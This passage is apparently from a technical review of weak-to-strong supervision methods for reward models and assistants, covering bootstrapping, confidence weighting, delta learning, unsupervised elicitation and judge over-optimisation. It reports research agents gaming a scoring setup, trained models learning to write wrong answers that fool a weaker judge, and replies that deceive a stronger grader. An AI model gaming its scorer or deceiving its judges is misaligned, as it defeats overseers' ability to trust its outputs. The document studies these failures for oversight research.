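If recovery falls as the gap between supervisor and student widens, several small steps in model size may work better than one large step. In *bootstrapping*, the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student.

For example, suppose a supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles and the largest model's ceiling is 60%. If direct training recovers a tenth of the gap, the student solves 24%. Now suppose training goes through two intermediate models with ceilings of 35% and 48%, and each step recovers 40% of its own gap. The three models in turn solve 26%, 35% and 45%, so the final student recovers about 62% of the original gap.

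For chess, Burns and colleagues bootstrapped through two intermediate model sizes, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where naive finetuning had levelled off. Bootstrapping improved language classification only slightly and reward models not at all, probably because naive PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

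The method is also risky when the supervisor makes systematic mistakes. Each student tends to average out random errors but keep the systematic ones, so the next model in the chain trains on labels that repeat those mistakes more consistently. A developer can check for this by measuring how many of the original supervisor's mistakes remain at each step.

### Generative finetuning

A student may also fall short because the intended concept isn't salient enough. *Generative finetuning* tries to make the concept more salient by continuing the student's ordinary text-prediction training on material related to the task before training it on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training a language model to predict online reviews gave it a clear internal representation of sentiment.

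For the ChatGPT reward models, the extra round of text prediction described earlier raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR also rose when the supervisor had the same extra training.

The method reached a PGR of 30–40% with early stopping, but the researchers chose the stopping point using reference labels, so this result shows only what a perfect stopping rule might achieve.

Part of the gain may also come from training on replies written by people or stronger models. The training text included the replies that people rated worst, so it did not directly reveal which replies people preferred. But overseers of a superhuman model would have no replies from a stronger model to train on.

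Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by repeating the experiment with replies written only by weaker models. Researchers could also give the student the same amount of unrelated conversation. If that helped just as much, the gain would come from exposure to dialogue in general rather than from these particular replies.

### Filtering and weighting weak labels

When the supervisor's confidence predicts its accuracy, a developer can discard the low-confidence labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not once their accuracy reached 70–80%. The drawback of filtering is that the student loses most of its data, and the remaining examples are mostly easy ones.

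EleutherAI filtered the training data using the student's knowledge instead of the supervisor's confidence. It trained simple classifiers on the student's internal representations and dropped the 10% of examples where the classifiers disagreed most with the weak labels. Students trained on the remaining data did worse than those given ordinary weak-to-strong training.

Weighting keeps all the data but makes doubtful labels count for less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, propose a version for preferences called CW-PO. They first train a small reward model on a sample of human comparisons, then use it to pick the better response in the remaining pairs. Finally, they train the strong model on those choices, multiplying the loss on each pair by

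weight = 2 × sigmoid(difference between the weak scores) − 1.

A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10 and a difference of 2 gives 0.76, so the clearer preference counts more than seven times as much.

The strong model in these experiments is an assistant, not a reward model, and it learns by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) or a related method. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference, so it needs no separate reward model.

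Afzali and colleagues scored each assistant by how often an independent reward model rated its responses above those the assistant gave before preference training. The table gives averages over two pairs of models, three datasets and three preference losses. All three methods used the same pairs.

| Labels for the strong model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human choices | 65.8% |
| Weak choices, all weighted equally | 65.7% |
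| Weak choices, weighted by confidence | 69.1% |

Weighting also beat filtering, and the best cut-off for filtering varied between datasets. The weak models agreed with human labels on only 63–69% of pairs, roughly the range in which filtering helped in 2023, so the two studies are consistent.

CW-PO with human labels on 20% of the pairs scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for standard DPO with human labels on all of them. The difference is small, and each figure comes from a single training run. In another comparison on the same data, CW-PO with 30% of the human labels scored 2.0 points below full human labelling for one student and 2.5 points above it for another.

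The measure makes the comparison with human labels harder to interpret. Before preference training, each assistant learned to imitate the responses its own labels marked as preferred, so the assistants had different starting points. Since the score measures improvement over the starting point, a higher score does not necessarily mean a better final assistant. The advantage over unweighted weak labels also shrank for larger students, and on Anthropic's data it disappeared for the largest Qwen model.

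Weighting can't correct confident mistakes. In the earlier two-feature example, the supervisor detected a difference of 2 in the wrong direction when polite wording hid condescension. That wrong label would get a weight of 0.76, while a pair with a subtle difference in tone, on which the supervisor rightly had low confidence, would get a weight near zero.

### Learning from two weak responses

A weak model can write responses in addition to judging them. Training a stronger student to imitate those responses tends to make it worse, but the difference between two weak responses can still indicate how the student should change to improve.

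Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained students to prefer a small model's response to an even smaller model's. They assumed that the larger model's response was better rather than judging each pair. This assumption agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs.

One study used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open assistant that had already learned to follow instructions. The original Tülu 3 recipe relied on responses from much larger models and judgements from GPT-4o.

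| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preferences | 63.0 |

The method also worked on tasks where the student was already better than both weak models. On school mathematics problems, the student initially scored 76.0% and the larger Llama model scored 75.7%. Training the student to imitate the larger Llama model's responses lowered its score to 70.3%, but training it to prefer those responses to the smaller model's raised its score to 81.5%.

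This can work because tendencies that the two weak models share largely cancel out, leaving the ways the better one differs. Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. In a model with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy will improve a student with 80% accuracy. The result depends on the teachers' errors being mostly unrelated to the student's. Goel and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

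The comparison shows the student which way to change but not how far. In one test, a model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per response learned to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, and then wrote 81. If the larger weak model is slightly more verbose or flattering than the smaller one, the student could similarly exaggerate that habit.

Results improved as the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5, then levelled off. Two of the 21 combinations of Qwen models made the student worse. In those two cases, the rejected responses came from models much stronger than the student, and training made both the chosen and rejected responses less probable. The student may have been learning to avoid good behaviour.

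*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares a weak model before and after preference training, and generates responses by favouring words that the training made more probable. Suppose training raises one word's probability from 10% to 30% and lowers another's from 50% to 40%. The method picks the first word, because its probability tripled while the other's fell. It excludes words that are very improbable under the trained model, so a word can't be picked just because its tiny probability tripled.

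The strong model first learns to imitate the weak model's contrastive responses. It then writes its own responses and learns by DPO to prefer the contrastive ones. With weak models of three billion parameters and strong models of seven or eight billion, the average gain over the base models was about 16.5% on two instruction-following tests. The DPO step assumes that the weak model's contrastive response is better than the strong model's own. If it isn't, the strong model could learn to prefer the worse response, so having people check a sample is worthwhile.

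Afzali and colleagues describe a related method, weak-to-strong preference optimisation, as transferring the change in a weak model's behaviour to a stronger model. Studies of all these methods, like those of CW-PO, score the finished assistant and not its accuracy on preference pairs, so their results can't be compared with PGR. Tülu 3's original preferences aren't a strong ceiling either, because they differ from the weak data in both responses and labels.

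### Eliciting preferences without weak labels

If the student already represents the right concept, it may not need a supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. It gives a set of labels the score

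score = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions.

For preferences, the contradiction rule is that response A can't be both better and worse than response B. Without this rule, the method almost always gave every comparison the same label.

The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the current labels. It then fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it avoid settling on a poor set of labels. The model then trains on the final labels.

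ICM reached 68.0% accuracy on preference pairs from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Those human labels were fairly noisy because they came from one annotator per pair, whereas the test labels were the majority view of four.

Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model based on Claude Sonnet 4. Trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it scored 79% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It beat a model trained on 512 human labels but did worse than one trained on 5,000. The model with 5,000 human labels had its clearest lead on two difficult parts of the test, where it scored 66% and most of the others scored close to chance.

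They also trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with an unsupervised reward model and the other with a human-supervised one. The two scored about the same on average, but the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't show which assistant people would prefer.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for moral judgements. A reward model trained with ICM was 71.3–75.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

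ICM can only bring out a concept that the model already connects with the question. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. This seriously limits its use for reward models, because some of what labellers reward comes from their particular instructions. Anthropic's later attempt to correct weak labels with a base model's own preferences, described above, ran into a similar problem on production data.

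Later work suggests that the benchmarks were easy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This alone recovered 53–93% of the gap between the untrained model and the same model prompted with many correct labels. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions recovered 83–100%.

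The simple methods did about as well as finetuning on correct labels only when the training set was small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell almost to chance. Large sets of correct labels probably teach the model something new that elicitation can't supply.

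In an attempt to reproduce ICM, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without reference labels would not have known when to stop. One of the original benchmarks, TruthfulQA, also leaked information, because its contradiction rule used the correct answers to decide which responses had to share a label.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on harder data, but not ICM itself or the confidence loss. In one experiment, they added a remark to each mathematics problem saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another, the methods had to label political statements as true or false, and nearly all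 of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. This suggests that an unsupervised reward model could strongly favour one answer to questions that divide people. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no reference labels to check against.

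### Choosing a method

The baseline should be naive finetuning with the same data and model sizes. For a balanced yes-or-no task with a wide gap, the confidence loss is the obvious method to try next. For a reward model built on a base model, generative finetuning has the most direct evidence, though the replies used for finetuning should come from models no stronger than the supervisor. Developers who only need a better assistant and have a few thousand human comparisons can try confidence weighting.

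| Method | Suitable task | What it needs | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Yes-or-no questions with a wide gap between models | A known or estimated share of "yes" answers | One answer dominates, or near-ties become confident |
| Bootstrapping | Tasks where PGR falls as the gap widens, such as chess | Models of intermediate size and new data for each step | The original supervisor's mistakes persist at every step |
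| Generative finetuning | Reward models built on base models | Prompts and replies, without preference labels | Replies come from stronger models, or the ceiling lacks the extra training |
| Confidence filtering | Tasks with very poor weak labels, around 60% accurate | A supervisor whose confidence tracks its accuracy | Whole types of difficult example disappear |
| Confidence weighting (CW-PO) | Training an assistant with few human labels | A small reward model and some human comparisons | The supervisor is confident on pairs that style decides |
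| Delta learning | General training of an assistant | Two weak models with a clear difference in quality | Responses get longer or more heavily formatted, or chosen responses become less probable |
| Contrastive weak-to-strong training | General training of an assistant | A weak model from before and after preference training | The student's own responses are already better |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Concepts the student already represents well | Unlabelled examples and a rule for contradictions | Labels collapse to one answer, or follow a more salient feature than the intended one |

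## Whether the gains hold elsewhere

A training method's gain in PGR is measured on particular data, with a particular pair of models. A developer who adopts the method will use other prompts and probably a larger student, and will then train an assistant to score as highly as possible on the resulting reward model. Any of these changes could undo the gain, so the method needs testing under each of them.

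### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, far above most earlier figures for reward modelling. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents had searched for ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The researchers built three sets of yes-or-no tasks, each with one test on familiar data and one on unfamiliar data.

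| Task | Training data and familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat reply is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a mathematical solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

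Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods: training the student on all the weak labels, training it only on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and using reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that would help its supervisor. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23.

The nine agents then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They had no reference labels, but they could train models, read one another's findings and code, and submit predictions for scoring. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human result.

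The comparison with the human researchers is uneven because the agents had far more working time. The agents could also make unlimited submissions, which turned the test set, including the unfamiliar chat data, into a validation set. Performance on a new task is therefore better evidence of whether the gains hold elsewhere than the 0.97 result.

### How the posterior-label method works

One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be right and corrects the doubtful ones. It combines the supervisor's choice with the strong model's own opinion in six steps:

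1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Average its answers to get a prior probability for each reply.
2. Record some features of each pair, including the supervisor's confidence, the strength of the strong model's preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on pairs with given features.
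4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the supervisor's choice, which gives a posterior probability that each reply is better.
5. Sharpen the confident probabilities and soften the uncertain ones, then train the student on them as soft labels.
6. Use the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

The third step seems to need reference labels, but the method gets round this by considering both possible answers. For two replies A and B,

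P(supervisor picks B) = P(A is better) × P(picks B if A is better) + P(B is better) × P(picks B if B is better).

The method looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual choices most probable, given the strong model's prior.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor is estimated to pick B 40% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is better. The posterior probability for A is

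(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.54,

so the new label narrowly favours A. If the supervisor were more reliable and picked B only 10% of the time when A was better and 90% when B was better, the probability for A would fall to 21%, and the label would stay with B.

The method can correct a mistake only where the two models disagree. If both score a polite but condescending reply higher than a better one, Bayes' rule increases confidence in the wrong label.

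### A method based on consistency

The best method that Wen and colleagues explain in detail reached 0.93. Because a sound judgement shouldn't depend on which reply comes first, the method uses a simple classifier to find a signal inside the strong model that reverses when the two replies are swapped. The classifier doesn't show which end of this signal means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.

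The student then trains mainly on pairs where the classifier and the weak label agree. Next, the method tries small random changes to the student's added weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that make its predictions more confident and more consistent between the two orders. The final prediction combines 16 students trained this way.

The last stage uses no labels, and a student can be consistent without being right. For example, a student that always picked the longer reply would be perfectly consistent and could be completely confident. The method therefore depends on the earlier stages to point the student towards the right concept.

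### From chat to mathematics and code

To test whether the ideas would transfer, the researchers applied two that had worked on chat preferences to mathematics and code. They allowed changes to settings, such as the learning rate, but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second idea had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

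According to Wen and colleagues, the second idea failed because it relies heavily on the strong model's answers before finetuning, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Before finetuning, a developer could check for this problem by measuring the strong model's accuracy on a small sample with reference labels.

The agents also found several ways to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Testing on unfamiliar problems wasn't enough to expose the shortcuts, because some of those in the mathematics and code data worked there too. A test set built in the same way as the training data can contain the same accidental clues, so the final test needs data from another source, as well as data that nobody used in development.

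Chen, Wen and Kirchner later applied this lesson in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so failing to improve on any one of them reduced it to zero. The agents saw neither the test examples nor a further held-out benchmark.

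For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. These experiments didn't use labels from a weak model, so they aren't direct evidence about PGR. But they suggest that a weak-to-strong method would be more likely to transfer if it were developed on several datasets.

### Larger models

How PGR changes with student size depends on the task. In the 2023 experiments, larger students had higher PGR in language classification but lower PGR in chess. A method tuned on a four-billion-parameter student therefore needs to be tested separately on a larger one.

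Wen and colleagues tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, where its gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, although it scored only 0.78 on the small models. The Sonnet 4 result doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

The calculation above shows why the base model's weak preferences between the replies could correct few of the supervisor's labels. If the strong model gives A a 52% chance of being better instead of 70%, and the supervisor's error rates stay the same, the posterior probability for A is 35% instead of 54%. The label stays B, and the student trains on much the same labels as before.

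The researchers suggest a more general reason for the poor result, besides the crude way they asked for those preferences. The agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents developed them on, and a larger model may not share those features. Conversely, ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones.

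Chen and colleagues had more success with larger models, with their methods still reducing bad behaviour in models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had developed them on. In another experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version.

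In that experiment, the weaker model designed the training, but the audit was used to judge which attempts had worked. The overseers in a weak-to-strong experiment have no such measure. The result is still encouraging for developers who can measure the behaviour they want, even if they need a weaker model's help to produce it.

### Testing reward models on other people's preferences

In May 2026, Le and colleagues trained each supervisor and student on one dataset, using the six datasets and the Llama and Qwen pairs described earlier. They then tested both models on the other two datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

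A *preference shift* of this kind can be large even within one group. The average preferred reply is 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The prompts, the sources of the replies and the labelling rules also differ. Because these all change together, the study can measure the effect of moving between datasets but can't attribute it to any one difference.

PGR can take extreme values when supervisor and ceiling are close, so the researchers added three measures in percentage points. The dataset used for training is the source, and the new one is the target:

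- weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) = student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy, on the source
- absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) = student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy, on the target
- net transfer score (NTS) = AOG − any amount by which the student falls below its supervisor on the source.

The third measure penalises a student that does better on new data only by getting worse on the data it trained on. The table shows results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. SEAM is an existing method in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each label and the weak model makes the final choice.

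| | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) | WRG | AOG | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.03% | 52.96% | | | |
| Student, naive finetuning | 75.74% | 54.42% | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.91% | 61.02% | −2.12 | 8.06 | 5.94 |
| Student, SEAM | 58.36% | 62.91% | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| Student, anchoring | 77.60% | 61.15% | 3.57 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| Ceiling trained on HelpSteer3 | 79.34% | 60.98% | | | |

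The naive student kept most of its lead over its supervisor on the new data, but it was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A reward model can therefore have a positive AOG even when it is nearly useless on the target data.

Weak labels caused only part of the naive student's shortfall on Anthropic Helpful. A strong model trained on that dataset scored 72.64%, 18.2 points above the naive student. The ceiling model, trained on HelpSteer3's human labels, scored 11.7 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. The change of dataset therefore accounts for 11.7 of the 18.2 points, and the weak labels for the other 6.6 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

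Across all 24 transfers, naive students scored 6.37 points below models trained on the target. The change of dataset accounted for 5.22 points of this gap, and weak labels for only 1.15. Weak labels had lowered scores by about 1 point on familiar data, so their effect was only slightly larger on unfamiliar data.

Naive students also outperformed their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers. Their average lead was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. The results mainly show that reward models, including those trained on human labels, transfer poorly between preference datasets. They are much weaker evidence that weak-to-strong gains in particular disappear on new data.

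### Anchoring the student's representation

Le and colleagues suspected that finetuning on one dataset pulls the student's internal representation towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their method, *representation anchoring*, penalises this movement. It keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before finetuning, runs both models on each reply, and compares their internal states in the last layer. The loss for a pair is

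loss = weak preference loss + λ × (drift on reply A + drift on reply B),

where drift is the average squared difference between the two models' internal states over the tokens of the reply. The first term teaches the student the supervisor's preferences, and the second makes it costly to do so by rewriting what the model already represents. Developers discard the frozen copy after training. In a representative run, the method made training about 14% longer.

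In the worked example, anchoring raised target accuracy by 6.7 points over naive finetuning and also helped on the source. The anchored student did slightly better on the target than the ceiling model trained on human labels for HelpSteer3. Averaged over all 24 transfers, anchoring reduced the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it could do little to reduce the 5.22 points lost to the change of dataset.

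Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. That count overstates how broad the advantage is, because it includes both AOG and NTS for every transfer. The two measures are identical whenever a student does at least as well as its supervisor on the source, and the anchored students always did. On accuracy alone, anchoring was best in 11 of the 24 transfers, SEAM in seven, naive finetuning in four and the confidence loss in two.

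Some transfers still failed. When Qwen models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student scored 2.61 points below its supervisor. The ceiling model trained on HelpSteer3 also scored about a point below that supervisor, so better weak labels probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't solve it either.

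The researchers tested whether anchoring worked simply by limiting how much the student learned from the weak labels. They used other ways of limiting finetuning on the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. On Anthropic Helpful, anchoring gave an AOG of 8.19, compared with 4.16 for a penalty on changes to the weights and 3.80 for early stopping. On UltraFeedback, the weight penalty did better than anchoring, at 9.03 compared with 7.93. Preserving what the model learned in pretraining seems to help, but the best way to do so may depend on the target.

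Of the three anchoring penalties the researchers tried, the weakest (λ = 0.0001) worked best, and stronger ones kept the student from learning the task. They chose this value on HelpSteer3 with the Llama models, the same setting as the worked example, and then used it everywhere else. The results for other datasets and for Qwen are therefore a fairer test of the method.

A further experiment supports the researchers' explanation. They froze the trained Llama students and fitted a linear probe to each student's internal states, using human labels from HelpSteer3. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe was 60.0% accurate for the anchored student and 55.1% for the naive one. The anchored student had kept more information useful for judging unfamiliar preferences, although 60% is still poor accuracy.

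### Optimising against the reward

Neither Burns and colleagues nor Le and colleagues trained an assistant against their reward models. In the best-of-four test described earlier, anchored students chose correctly 2.2 percentage points more often than naive ones, on average. The test is a useful first check, but a short calculation shows how much it could miss.

Suppose one reply in a hundred flatters the user excessively, and the reward model always gives such replies the highest score although people dislike them. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of these replies, so the mistake lowers accuracy on pairs by at most about 2 percentage points. But if the reward model picks the best of four random replies, it has a 4% chance of picking a flattering one, and this rises to 63% with 100 replies and over 99% with 500. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would train the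 assistant to give such replies more often.

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training against an imperfect reward improves true quality at first and then reduces it, while the reward keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the training data for smaller reward models, and later graded the assistants trained against those models. Larger assistants gained less from the training, but their apparent and true rewards differed by about as much as those of smaller assistants.

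*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that, in earlier work, larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation. The reward models in those experiments were smaller than the model that labelled their data. A weak-to-strong student already has plenty of capacity, and many of its errors come from the labels, so making it larger or giving it more labels from the same supervisor might not help as much.

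### Stronger models trained on a weaker judge's verdicts

Later experiments come closer to weak supervision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Its reward came from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the answer key. The researchers used the key only to measure accuracy and to train a separate model for comparison.

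The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked and then declined as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The decline began sooner with an even weaker judge. The table shows accuracy on new problems, and for the trained models it gives the peak.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
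| Model rewarded by the judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Model rewarded by an answer key | 77.3% |

If the judge counts as the weak supervisor and the model trained with the answer key as the ceiling, the model rewarded by the judge reached a peak PGR of 56%. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor under reinforcement learning too. But finding the peak required the answer key, because an overseer with only the judge's verdicts would have seen the reward rising and had no reason to stop training.

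The *debate* in the third row adds a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge decides. The same model plays both roles and receives a higher reward as critic when the judge rejects the solution. Debate raised the PGR calculated above to 76%. Kenton and colleagues report 45% because they measure the improvement from the peak of ordinary training instead of from the judge's own accuracy.

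Debate helped more by keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. Debate worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time because the judge favoured length.

### How much the judge's own accuracy matters

Over-optimisation might get worse as the gap between the judge and the model grows, or it might depend more on the judge's own accuracy. Weakening the judge changes both the gap and the judge's accuracy, so the debate experiment can't separate their effects. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared 12 combinations of small models and judges on school mathematics. Most of the judges were larger than the models they supervised.

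Even so, no combination produced a detectable gain in accuracy on new problems. In one case, a three-billion-parameter judge accepted 65% of a smaller model's answers at the start and 93% after 150 training steps, while the smaller model's accuracy fell from 61% to 44%. The same model gained about 5 points when an answer key supplied the reward, so it was capable of improving.

More accurate judges accepted fewer new wrong answers by the end of training. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the model that was further behind its judge learned to fool it sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a judge larger than the model offers little protection if the judge makes mistakes that the model can find.

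*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that false positives, where bad answers receive a high reward, generally do more damage than false negatives, where good answers receive a low one. False negatives tend to slow learning, but a model can learn to find and repeat bad answers that earn a high reward. The survey also notes that averaging several reward models reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it. Averaging would help least with a mistake that all the reward models learned from the same supervisor.

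In the earlier two-feature example, a polite insult with a high score is a false positive, and a plain but respectful reply with a low score is a false negative. PGR counts both errors equally. A developer could learn more by searching for bad replies with very high scores than by measuring accuracy on another thousand ordinary pairs.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

Experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) support the earlier point that similarly accurate reward models can produce very different assistants. The researchers trained Qwen judges to reproduce a larger model's scores for general chat replies. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The two kinds differed much less in their agreement with the larger model after finetuning than before.

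The researchers then trained assistants against these judges. When the judge gave its score immediately, the assistant's reward rose while the larger model's rating of it fell. When the judge reasoned first, both rose. But some of those highly rated assistants had learned to write replies that deceived the larger model too, and these replies scored well on a popular public benchmark with a different judge. A strong AI grader can therefore miss the same failure as the reward model, so people still need to read a sample of the replies.

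These experiments used judges that were weaker than the model in training, or that had learned from a stronger model. A direct test of weak-to-strong reward models would train three assistants from the same starting point, one against the supervisor, one against the student and one against the ceiling. The assistants would then be graded by people or against a reliable answer key, after an amount of training fixed in advance because a real overseer couldn't tell when performance peaked. If the three assistants scored 50, 53 and 60, the student's reward model would have recovered 30% of the available improvement, whatever its PGR on preference pairs. Repeating this at several points in training would show whether that share lasts as the assistants learn to exploit their reward models.

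## What the results mean for overseeing stronger models

Every experiment described so far used reference labels or a stronger grader to measure the student's performance. Developers overseeing a model more capable than themselves would have neither for the judgements they most need. They would train the model on their own imperfect labels and then have to decide how far to trust the result.

### The plan and its assumptions

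Suppose a future assistant writes programs too long for anyone to review. Its developers can still label shorter programs as safe or dangerous to run, with some mistakes. They finetune a strong pretrained model on those labels, hoping it learns to give its own judgement of danger rather than copy theirs. They can then use the finetuned model as a classifier that flags dangerous programs, or as a reward model for training the assistant. Burns and colleagues hoped to draw out judgements about honesty and instruction-following in the same way. They describe their methods as proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them.

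The plan depends on several assumptions. Besides the one about human values discussed earlier, Burns and colleagues named these:

- Pretrained base models are capable but have no long-term goals of their own, so they don't deceive their developers.
- The concepts that developers care about, such as honesty, are natural to the model, which represents them clearly and in roughly the way people mean them.
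- Those concepts are precise enough to withstand the optimisation that developers apply to them.
- Models improve gradually enough for developers to use moderately superhuman ones to solve the rest of the alignment problem, and moderately superhuman models are good enough to do it.

The over-optimisation experiments count against the third assumption for today's reward models. The second assumption probably holds for some concepts and not others, since students recovered far more of the performance gap on language classification than on ChatGPT preferences. Weak-to-strong experiments hardly test the first assumption, because their students have no apparent reason to mislead anyone. A student that did have a reason could give the expected answers throughout training and testing, and its PGR would look normal.

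### How people differ from small supervisors

Pretraining data consists largely of human writing, including people's mistaken judgements and their reasons for them, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human labeller would say. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting the outputs of small models. With human supervisors, "what the labeller would choose" could be as easy for a student to learn as "which reply is better", and only the labeller's choice fits all the labels, including the mistaken ones.

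This difference probably makes PGR too high in current experiments. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the ceiling model answers 90. A student that repeats 18 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes and adds 2 of its own scores 80, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that predicted its supervisor better might repeat 27 of the mistakes and add 1. It would score 72, and PGR would fall to 0.1.

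Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is reassuring. But the supervisors were small models, and the trend could reverse with human supervisors. Recovery also fell to almost nothing when the prompt included the weak label. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results are similar when third-grade children, aged about eight or nine, supervise the strongest models. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

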